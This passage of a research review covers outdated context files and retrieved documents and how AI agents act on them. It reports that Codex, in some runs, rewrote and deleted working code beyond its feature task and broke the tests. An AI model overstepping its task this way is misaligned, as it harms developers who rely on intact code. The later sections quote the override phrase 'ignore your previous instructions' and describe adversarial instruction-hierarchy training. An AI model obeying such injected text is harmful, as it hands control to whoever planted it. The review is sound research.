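$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-(1-0.0127)^{51} \approx 48\%.$$

The actual share was about half of that, partly because stale references cluster. One rewrite can remove several functions that the same context file mentions, while other repositories have few references or rarely delete anything. The share of affected repositories also depends on how long the context files are. A team that doubles the length of its file will probably have more stale lines, even if each line is as reliable as before.

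The 23.0% includes some false alarms. Either Treude or Baltes checked a random sample of 50 references that the tool had classed as stale. Of these, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. Many of the false alarms were ordinary English words that had once happened to appear in the code. But the method also misses references that developers added after the file's first version. Treude and Baltes therefore present the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

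### The most popular repositories

A third measurement produced much higher numbers. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) examined 452 of the most-starred repositories on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow, on 18 October 2026. Almost half had a context file in one of the usual places. The median file had not been updated for 48 days, and its repository had received 229 commits in that time.

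In the median context file that named any paths, 22% of the paths matched nothing in the repository. Gholinejad then excluded strings that were probably not meant as paths to stored files, such as bare file extensions and build-generated folders, and counted only names containing a slash. This reduced the figure to 9.5%.

| Study | Items checked | Items that failed the check | Repositories or files with at least one |
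|---|---|---|---|
| Ghimire and Damian | Paths | 5.3% (about 2.2% real errors) | 28% of projects |
| Treude and Baltes | Names of code elements | 1.27% | 23% of repositories |
| Gholinejad, all candidates | Paths | 32% | 71% of files |
| Gholinejad, strictest count | Paths | 19% | 61% of files |

The table pools the paths from all files, so its percentages for Gholinejad are higher than those for the median file.

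Much of the difference probably comes from the matching rules. Gholinejad accepted a path only if it started from the top of the repository or from the context file's own folder. Ghimire and Damian also accepted a path that matched the end of a longer one, so a path given relative to one package of a large project would pass their test and fail Gholinejad's. Gholinejad also didn't estimate by hand how many of the mismatches were real errors, so those results should be compared with Ghimire and Damian's 5.3%, not their 2.2%. Gholinejad had a reason to want high numbers, having proposed a tool for keeping project knowledge current, but openly acknowledges how much the numbers depend on the method.

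One of Gholinejad's results counts against the prediction that stale entries accumulate in neglected files. The share of unmatched paths in a file had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with the number of commits its repository had received since the file was last updated. This is weak evidence, because most of the missing paths in Ghimire and Damian's data had never existed. If the same is true of Gholinejad's data, paths that were never valid could hide an increase in stale ones. A better test would follow only paths that were once correct, in files that nobody edits, for a year or more.

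### Whether anyone edits the files

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether developers maintain context files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 private repositories from 27 companies never changed after being added. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that developers had edited 81.8% of instruction sets in popular public repositories.

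The two percentages measure different things. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues counted individual files of many types, including context files, tool settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialized agents. Only 217 of the 441 repositories had any such file, so the study could not measure upkeep in the others. The 38 repositories with the most elaborate setups averaged about 16 files each, so they held roughly 600 of the study's 1,046 files.

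Zarzycki treated the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files at the top level of a repository as one instruction set and counted it as edited if its text had changed at least once. Suppose a company has a CLAUDE.md that someone edits every week and 15 command files that nobody touches. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues would count 15 of the 16 files as never modified, while Zarzycki would count one edited instruction set.

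Other studies fall between these extremes, and the share of unedited files shrinks as the unit gets broader and the data more recent:

| Study | Sample | Unit | Never edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Company repositories, January 2025 to February 2026 | Any AI configuration file | 74% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | Open source, 2025 | AGENTS.md file | 50% |
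| Ghimire and Damian | Open source, early 2026 | Context file | 38% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Open source projects that use agents | Context file | 33–41%, depending on the tool |
| Zarzycki | Popular open source, October 2026 | CLAUDE.md file | 32% |
| Zarzycki | Same | AGENTS.md file | 20% |
| Zarzycki | Same | Both files together | 18% |

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) covered only 155 AGENTS.md files, when the format was new. A file that is a few weeks old has had little chance to change, and none of these percentages is adjusted for age. Zarzycki's sample was also limited to projects with at least 1,000 stars and recent activity, which favors those with people available to make edits.

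In 1,540 of the 2,388 repositories where Zarzycki found both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md mainly directs the agent to AGENTS.md. A one-line pointer can stay correct for years without edits, which may explain part of the gap between the two file types.

Even so, company repositories may get less upkeep than popular open-source projects. In the company study, typically only one person had ever worked on the AI files in repositories with simpler setups. But nobody has measured upkeep in both groups the same way.

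An edit is also weak evidence that a file is accurate, since most edits add instructions, and a team can do that without rereading the old ones. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits that changed an existing context file. Developers added instructions in 66 of them, reworded or adjusted existing ones in 32, and deleted instructions in at most 19. In the full data, the median commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool.

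An unedited file may still be useful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also studied open-source projects that had started using coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% in those without AI configuration files and by 27% in those with them. This doesn't prove that the files helped, because fewer than 4% of the projects with such files had added one before the month they started using an agent, and careful teams may be more likely to write them. The study also counted a placeholder the same as a well-maintained file, so it can't show whether upkeep makes a difference.

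### Two dated delays

Well-staffed projects also leave outdated instructions in place. Xu and Wu give two examples from 2026. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 days afterwards, one of its skill files (instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) still stated that the dashboard used React 18 and that agents should skip React 19 patterns. An AGENTS.md file in the repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed, and the instruction went uncorrected for 24 days.

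These delays are shorter than the median of 59 days for the uncorrected paths in Ghimire and Damian's data. But Xu and Wu picked their two examples as illustrations, and maintainers had eventually fixed both, so the examples are weak evidence of the typical delay.

### What these checks miss

A program could have caught the Codex mistake by noticing that the document was gone. The Supabase mistake is harder to catch, because "React 18" is neither a path nor a function name. A program would have to recognize it as a claim about a version and compare it with the project's list of dependencies. Treude and Baltes list such a check as future work.

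Many lines in context files can't be checked against the code. The shop's instruction "Accept refunds up to 30 days after purchase" contains no path or function name, so all three of the methods above would miss it. A program might find the number 14 in the code that handles refunds, but it couldn't tell whether the code or the instruction reflects what the shop now wants. The same problem applies to an instruction that agents leave a module alone because a customer depends on it, since the module may still exist after the customer has left.

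In Zarzycki's data, rules make up about 53% of the statements in an average repository's instructions, descriptions 30%, and references such as commands and pointers 18%. Language models classified the statements, and in a small test they agreed with a human reader about 82% of the time on which were rules and which were descriptions. Some rules, such as the dependency rules, can be tested against code, but many concern how people want the work done.

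A stated reason would help a maintainer decide whether such a rule still applies, but 74% of the instructions in Zarzycki's census include none. If the module rule named the customer, anyone who knew that the customer had left could delete it. Without the name, the safest choice is to keep the rule, so the file grows. Truth maintenance systems were designed to record such reasons.

The error rates for paths and names cover only the statements that are easiest to verify, so they are not estimates for whole files. Developers may also keep these statements more accurate than the rest, because a wrong path can make an agent's command fail visibly.

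There appears to be no comparable measurement for company help pages or internal documents. All the accuracy checks above used public repositories, and the company study recorded whether files changed, not whether they were correct. Measuring staleness in help pages would take a dated, machine-readable history of the policies themselves, which few companies keep, and probably someone at the company to judge each page. The low error rate for paths is a poor estimate of the error rate for help pages. One person can rename a folder and correct the context file in the same commit, but the manager who shortens a refund period may not know which pages mention it.

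## Experiments with outdated retrieved documents

Nobody knows how many of the help pages that agents use are out of date, but researchers can measure how outdated pages affect a model. Their experiments bear on the third prediction, that agents will often act on stale text. In most of the experiments, outdated documents caused many more errors than current ones, although the number of errors depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model also saw a current document.

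### Counting the correct answers that turn wrong

Ahmed and colleagues measure the harm by the share of a model's correct unaided answers that turn wrong once it sees a genuine but superseded document. They call this "stale-document poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the document:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{correct unaided answers that turn wrong}}{\text{all correct unaided answers}}$$

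In symbols, the rate for model $m$ is

$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i \in E_m} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i) \neq y_i^*\big].$$

Here $E_m$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly unaided, $q_i$ is a question, $d_i$ is the outdated document, $\hat{y}_m$ is the model's answer with that document, and $y_i^*$ is the answer that is correct now. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. If a model gets 50 of 80 questions right unaided, then gets 20 of those 50 wrong with the outdated document, the rate is 40%, because the other 30 questions are excluded.

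The test set contains 317 cases in which official guidance changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal changes is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies. Ahmed and colleagues took the old and new positions from dated official sources and reduced each to a single line giving the year and the approach recommended at the time. A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 185 of 200.

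### How much the instructions matter

Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered the medical questions under four prompt wordings. The outdated recommendation appeared under either a neutral header or one that called it the "most current" documentation. The prompt either gave no instruction about the document or told the model to follow it over conflicting prior knowledge.

| Header | Instruction | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
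|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | None | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral | Follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral header, the instruction to follow the document made another 19 of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. The samples were small (51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama), but a result this one-sided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

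The rates of 66% and 75% partly measure how often the model follows such an instruction. The rates of 30% and 37% are better evidence of poor judgment, because in those cases the model was free to ignore the document. The higher rates still matter in practice, since a shop may well tell its support agent to answer from the help pages.

The results for all four subjects come from the strongest wording, with the "most current" header and the instruction to follow the document:

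| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Llama-70B has both the highest rate and the lowest, so the subject seems to matter at least as much as the model. Larger models were not consistently safer. The instruction also had less effect outside medicine. In law, Llama-8B's rate rose only from 17% with a neutral header and no instruction to 20% with the strongest wording.

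Ahmed and colleagues repeated the medical test with current documents and told the models to follow them. None of the six models got a question wrong that it had answered correctly without documents, and they got 97–100% of the questions they had missed without documents right. The models thus almost always followed current documents and often followed outdated ones, which is unsurprising when the two look alike except for the year and the recommendation.

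GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, did no better in medicine. It answered 92–100% of the questions correctly unaided, depending on the subject, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). Outdated documents also overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't specify which instruction GPT-5.5 received, so it is unclear whether to compare the 89% with the rates near 35% or those near 75%.

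The single-line documents probably affect these rates, but it is hard to say in which direction. A real page might mention an old product version or a withdrawn drug, which would reveal its age, but it might also include convincing detail in support of its recommendation. The models had only one source and could not search for newer guidance, but an agent with a search tool could.

### The same document on two dates

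The outdated and current documents in these tests recommend different things, so the comparison can't show whether a model takes account of time. For another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 changes for which official sources state clearly when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document in two prompts that differed only in the date of the question, and had it choose between the old answer and the new one. The old answer was right if the date fell before the change and wrong if it fell after.

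Let $R_m(1)$ be the share of old answers while the document is valid, and $R_m(0)$ the share after it has been superseded. The measure is the difference:

$$G_m = R_m(1) - R_m(0)$$

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In some versions, the prompt also stated the validity boundary in a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Boundary in a sentence | Boundary in a table |
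|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, Qwen-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-70B in 7. When given a stated boundary, both switched in nearly all of them. The small models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but don't use them reliably. Another explanation is that the dates weren't enough. If a document is from 2015 and the question is from 2025, a model can't tell from the dates alone whether the guidance changed in between. It has to have learned that in training, and these models are least reliable on recent changes. Unaided, Llama-8B correctly answered every question about long-settled medical changes, but only 64% of those about recent ones.

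Once the prompt states the boundary, the model only has to compare two dates. The near-perfect scores therefore show that large models can apply a limit that someone has written down, but not that they could work out the limit themselves. In the shop's case, "30 days, for purchases before 1 March" would probably let a large model answer correctly about both February and March purchases.

Experiments on the models' internal workings support this reading. On up to 20 questions per model, Ahmed and colleagues copied the internal state that encodes the question's date from one prompt into the other. This strongly shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers, while the same swap around the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the network involved also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with checking whether a number exceeds a threshold, so they seem to perform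 comparisons in general.

A model can label a document as outdated and still use it. In a separate test, Llama-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers. Qwen-7B labeled most of the outdated documents "uncertain" and lost 36 of 49. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so neither model could see its own labels when it answered.

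### Old and new versions together

A search often returns several versions of the same information. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, studied this case earlier and on a much larger scale. They built their benchmark from monthly copies of Wikipedia, beginning with June and July 2024:

1. A program compares two copies of an article and finds the sentences that changed.
2. Simple rules and a small trained model discard changes of wording, which leaves the changes of fact.
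3. A language model writes a question about each fact, with the current answer and the outdated one.
4. Later copies supply new questions and updated answers, and the old answers stay in the data, marked as outdated.

The result was 96,124 questions and a search engine over 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles. An ordinary search returned outdated text among its first five results for 88% of questions and the current text for 87%. Ranking older pages lower reduced the share of questions with outdated results to 50%, but the search then found the current text for only 70%.

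Ouyang and colleagues then set the model's input by hand. Each question came with one passage containing the current answer and two irrelevant ones, with or without an outdated passage.

| Model | Correct without outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without outdated passage | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama-8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

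In the remaining cases, the model said it didn't know. Accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points, even though the correct answer was always in the input. Extra text alone doesn't explain the fall, because going from two irrelevant passages to six lowered Llama-70B's accuracy by less than half a point and the other models' by less than three. This comparison is useful because the single-document test didn't include one with an irrelevant document.

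Accuracy fell even though the prompt gave the current date, showed when each passage was last modified, and told the models to prefer the most recent information. The order of the passages also mattered, so an agent's answer can depend on how its retriever happens to rank them. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama-70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen-7B did better when the current passage came last (70%) than when it came first (42%).

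The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they looked almost identical to the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that outdated information on the web is more varied. But a company that leaves its old refund page online next to the new one would have much the same problem as their search engine.

Commercial search services can also work from old copies of web pages. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services with questions about 90 public pages. It classed 20 of the answers from Anthropic's service as stale, compared with 3 misses in a control test. The differences were much smaller for OpenAI (10 and 9) and Google (17 and 13). The method for spotting stale answers was imprecise and missed about half of them.

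### Software code and the option not to answer

Adding the current version usually helps a great deal. For *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 changes to how programmers call particular functions in five Python projects. They asked two models to write code that calls each function and varied which version of its source code the models saw. The prompts did not indicate which version was current.

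| Source code shown | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated calls | GPT-4.1-mini: outdated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both versions | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Current version only | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Without any source code, the models almost always failed too, but their mistakes varied and their calls matched neither version. With the old version, they instead made one plausible mistake, usually leaving out an argument that the function now requires. The percentages are rough because there were only 17 cases, and Weng and colleagues told the models to use the code they saw. Unlike in the Wikipedia test, the order of the two versions made no overall difference.

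Whether a model may decline to answer also affects how often it gives outdated answers. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on old and new versions of facts such as configuration settings, identical except for the value. When allowed to abstain, the model gave the old value for 5–30% of questions, depending on the kind of fact. When forced to answer, it did so for 15–40%. Tests that force an answer therefore overstate how often a system that can decline would give stale answers. But when allowed to abstain, the model answered only 20–43% of the questions correctly. These figures are only a rough guide, because each test had at most 30 cases and Yadav sells a memory product that removes superseded facts.

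### Results with newer models

Most of these figures come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024. Newer models seem to handle a mixture of old and new pages better. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models real web pages for 144 questions about recent events and other changing facts. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the pages with the right answer. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, or nine fewer correct answers. Two recent open models lost 6.3 and 7.5 percentage points.

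These losses are half to two thirds of the 12 points Llama-70B lost on the Wikipedia questions. The comparison is loose because the questions and pages differ, but it suggests that models that reason before answering have become better at choosing between dated versions.

Models given both an outdated and a correct page seem to choose between them largely by date. When Hu and colleagues swapped the pages' dates and left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. This is compatible with the finding that dates alone did little in the 50-change experiment, because a model can pick the newer of two conflicting pages but has no second date to compare when it sees only one old page.

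Hu and colleagues criticize the Wikipedia benchmark and a similar one because the current document is almost always the most recent, so a model could score well by always picking the newest page. In their harder tests, GPT-5.4-mini's loss grew to 15.3 points when they added pages that answered a slightly different question, many of them newer than the right page, and to 27.8 points when they also included invented claims and old pages with fresh dates. An old help page that someone has reformatted and redated could mislead a model in the same way, though the test doesn't separate the effect of redated pages from that of invented claims.

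With live web search, the larger GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the same 144 questions correctly. Hu and colleagues traced the failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly to conflicting pages that misled the models, and less to searches that missed the right page. They also found errors in the benchmark's reference answers, 86% of which had arisen because the facts or the source pages had changed.

In medicine, models given both the old and the new guidance rarely use the old version outright. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Each prompt contained the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognized 98.0% of the changes and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6% of cases,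 but it included every important part of the change in only 77.9%.

Most of the incomplete answers contained no outdated content. Even Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that fully included only 58.5% of the changes, kept outdated content in just 5.9% of its answers. It more often left out a condition or misjudged how strongly the guideline now recommends something. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% of answers but barely changed the share of complete answers.

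The models kept old content more often when a change was partial. Qwen3-4B did so in about 11% of cases where a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation or extended it to more patients, compared with 3% where the guideline had added something new. If the shop cut its refund period to 14 days for most customers but kept 30 days for members, an agent might be more likely to mix the two policies than if the new period applied to everyone. A language model did most of the study's grading, but two clinicians who checked 300 answers found a similar gap between recognizing a change and fully including it.

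### When a model has knowledge of its own

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how much a model's own knowledge protects it from misleading text by pairing questions about news events with short passages supporting a false answer. The passages were invented rather than outdated, so the results apply only indirectly to stale documents, though both kinds of passage pose a similar problem when they conflict with what the model knows.

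When allowed to use both the passage and its own knowledge, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of questions about events before its training data ended, and for 92% of questions about later events, most of which it couldn't have known about. A model is also unlikely to know a shop's refund policy, so tests that include only questions a model can answer unaided may underestimate the harm from outdated private documents.

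The models did worse on the earlier events when they were told to judge whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline. GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose from 43% to 75%, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 87%. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

Giving the passage priority, rather than checking it, caused most of the harm. On a set of later events, Lai and Huang found that giving the passage priority without a check increased false answers, and adding the instruction to check reduced them in all five models tested. When the models were warned about misleading passages and told to trust their own knowledge first, they recovered 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that the checking instruction had displaced. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one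 percentage point.

However, trusting the model first is a poor general rule, because its own knowledge may be outdated. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four open models sometimes gave an outdated answer even though they also had the newer fact. Putting a date at the start of the question led them to give the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. The wording of a question therefore affects whether a model answers it correctly without retrieved documents, and so whether the question is included in the poisoning rate.

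*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model's own knowledge counts as one source of evidence, and neither it nor the context automatically overrides the other. In one test with wrong context, this reduced wrong answers given without warning from 69% to 11% for a Qwen model and from 26% to 14% for a Llama model. It works only if the model already knows something about the subject, so it would help little with the refund question.

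### Ranking documents by date

A system can also try to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It gives each document the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{supersession}}{10}.$$

Similarity measures how close the document is to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The supersession term is 1 if the document contains explicit wording about one version superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

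Suppose a collection covers 1990 to 2025 and includes an outdated page from 2017 and its replacement from 2024. The seven years between them are a fifth of the range, which gives the newer page an advantage of 0.1. The old page still ranks higher if its similarity to the question is greater by more than 0.2 and neither page mentions that the newer one replaced the older.

The test collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the re-ranker reduced the poisoning rate in all four comparisons:

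| Subject | Model | Ordinary search | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law | GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
| Medicine | Qwen-7B | 61% | 56% |
| Medicine | GPT-4o | 62% | 53% |

The gains are modest, ranging from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four are statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still wrong. In a simpler test, a rule that relied on correct dates reduced GPT-4o's errors from 16 of 66 to none.

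Without dates, the re-ranker made no significant difference. With wrong dates, it never selected the current document and did worse than ordinary search. It is therefore useful only if someone supplies correct dates. *TimelyRAG* (2026), which describes another time-aware re-ranker, notes that regulations often include the date they take effect, while many other documents don't.

A document's date is also a poor guide to when each of its statements is true. *NuggetIndex* (2026) gives the example of a document from 2018 containing a fact that stays true until 2022. Similarly, a help page can contain one sentence that became outdated last month and ten that are still correct, but ranking by date treats them all the same.

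Sometimes the older text is the right one. For example, courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time the country's Civil Code was introduced. The models chose the right law in over 70% of cases governed by the new law but in fewer than 25% of those governed by the old law. They had considerable knowledge of the different versions and the rules for when each applies, and hints about those rules helped substantially.

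*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes between preferring recent documents, which only changes their ranking, and recording that one document has replaced another, which rules out the old one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that, for legal questions, restricting the search to provisions in force on the relevant date was the most effective remedy. With the refund policy, this filter would retrieve the 30-day page for a February purchase, whereas ranking by date would favor the 14-day page and give the customer the wrong answer.

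## Experiments with agents given outdated instructions or observations

Unlike a model that sees only one retrieved document, a coding agent can compare an outdated line in a context file with the code that the line describes. Xu and Wu tested whether agents use this ability and found that they read the code but usually followed the context file anyway.

### Forty projects whose files contradict the code

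Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with a few working modules, a passing test suite, a context file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices of convention, drawn from 16 kinds. For each choice, the existing code consistently followed one convention and the context file specified another. For example, the code might report progress through Python's logging library while the file specified `print()`. The request never mentioned conventions. Each kind of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's general preference for logging would match the file in some projects and the code in others.

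The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent handled every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. For two of the four runs, a one-sentence instruction was added to the user's personal context file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The instruction was to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to list the disagreements in the final reply.

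| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the file, no extra sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that matched the code, no extra sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that matched the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict, no extra sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, no extra sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Without the extra sentence, the two agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their combined choices and the code in 4.2%. Adding the sentence raised the share that followed the code to 91.4%.

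Claude Code noticed the conflict. In one reply, it listed four existing modules and wrote that their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", concluding that the code was at fault.

Codex sometimes went further and changed working code to match the file. In the 20 runs where it did so, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, Codex followed AGENTS.md and replaced an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import the enumeration. A program that fails these tests may still work, since Codex may have changed everything consistently, but any other program that relied on the old version would break. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and every run passed its tests.

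The experiment put a conflict in every choice, so these rates measure what agents do when a conflict exists, but not how often conflicts arise. The agents also worked unattended, whereas a developer who read Claude Code's reply could have corrected both the file and the new code.

### An earlier test with a written standard

Two months earlier, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had reported an even more one-sided result in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They wrote ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and gave agents existing modules that contradicted either four or all ten of them. Across the 39 trials, with two agent programs, the agents followed the written rule in every contested decision.

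Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether the models were following the rules or just writing good code that happened to agree with them. They reversed some of the projects, so that the rules required the worse practice and the existing code used the better one. For example, the rules required amounts of money to be floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, while the existing code used whole cents. The agents still followed the rules.

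A further experiment compared three conditions, with ten trials each and 3,385 decisions in total:

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Good code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 33% |
| Good code and a standard that asked for the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. But deletion recovers only part of the loss, since agents without a standard followed the better practice only a third of the time, even though the surrounding code used it. An explicit instruction to follow the code seems to work better, judging by the 91.4% in the later study, although the projects and models differed.

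The third prediction was that agents would often act on stale text, but less uniformly than a rule engine would. These experiments support the first part well but not the second, at least for coding conventions, because the agents that followed STYLE.md did so about as uniformly as a rule engine would have.

### Instructions rank above tool output

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority that developers train models to follow when instructions conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed it by analogy with operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others. Without such an order, a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" could take control of an agent that opened it.

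In the current version at OpenAI, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe, system messages rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user and, last, the results of tool calls. The rule starts with the set $B_0$ of all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If $C_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, then

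$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. To train this behavior, Guo and colleagues had one model write low-ranked messages meant to make another disobey a high-ranked instruction, and rewarded the second model for obeying it anyway. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of such conflicts rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

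Codex, like Claude Code, inserts the project's context file into a user message, so an instruction there to use `print()` outranks code returned by a tool call. The extra sentence is in the same message, so it has the same rank as the file, and it specifically addresses conflicts between the file and the code.

Xu and Wu predicted from this account that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that the extra sentence would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. However, a simpler explanation predicts the same results: models follow explicit instructions, and existing code contains none. The hierarchy is a rule for conflicting instructions, and a module that uses logging contains no instruction to use it.

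The STYLE.md experiment also suggests that rank may not fully explain which source agents follow. STYLE.md was an ordinary project file, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, which would give it the same low rank as the code, yet it still prevailed. But the tasks included an instruction to reread the standard, which may have given it the authority of a user's request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether its authority, its form or the order of reading made the difference. A better test would keep a rule's wording fixed and change only where it appears, for example in the context file, a page the agent happens to open, or a code comment.

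### When the code is the outdated source

The extra sentence relies on the code being right. In all 40 of Xu and Wu's projects, the context file was the outdated source, so the study didn't test what happens when the file is right and the code is wrong.

This happens with rules that describe a goal, like some of the dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian studied. If a context file bans a component library that the team is gradually removing, an agent that follows the existing code will add more uses of it. Similarly, in the original STYLE.md projects, the rules described good practice and the code didn't. The agents wrote better code there because they didn't imitate the existing modules, and telling them to follow the code would presumably have made their work worse.

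A rough calculation shows how much depends on the mix of conflicts. Let $p$ be the share of conflicts in which the code is right, and suppose that agents would behave as they did in the 40 projects whichever source was right. Without the extra sentence, the share of right choices is

$$0.042\,p + 0.901\,(1-p).$$

With the sentence, it is at least $0.914\,p$. The sentence therefore helps if the code is right in more than about half of conflicts. The sentence should work well for renamed folders and upgraded libraries, where the code is nearly always right, and badly for rules about a planned architecture. The calculation counts every wrong choice as equally harmful, which understates the value of preventing Codex's rewrites.

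The second part of the sentence is useful in either case. In all 160 runs that included it, both agents listed the conflicts they found, so a team could decide for each one whether to correct the file or the code. A team can also write its goals so that they don't contradict the code. The instruction "Don't add new imports of this library; older screens still use it" is consistent with the current code, so an agent told to follow the code has less reason to ignore it.

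Xu and Wu suggest that developers train models to tell rules from descriptions. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description that a model can check. Some lines are both, such as the shop's "Accept refunds up to 30 days after purchase". If the shop had corrected this line on 1 March but forgotten to change its code, the code would be out of date, and an agent that followed the code would put the wrong deadline in its email.

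### Why knowledge of software gave little protection

These results seem to conflict with the retrieval tests by Ahmed and colleagues, in which outdated documents did the least damage on software questions. But those tests counted only questions the model had answered correctly unaided, and a model can learn in training whether a public library has replaced a function.

Both `print()` and logging are valid Python, and each project's team decides which to use. The existing code is therefore the only evidence against the file, and the agents gave it little weight.

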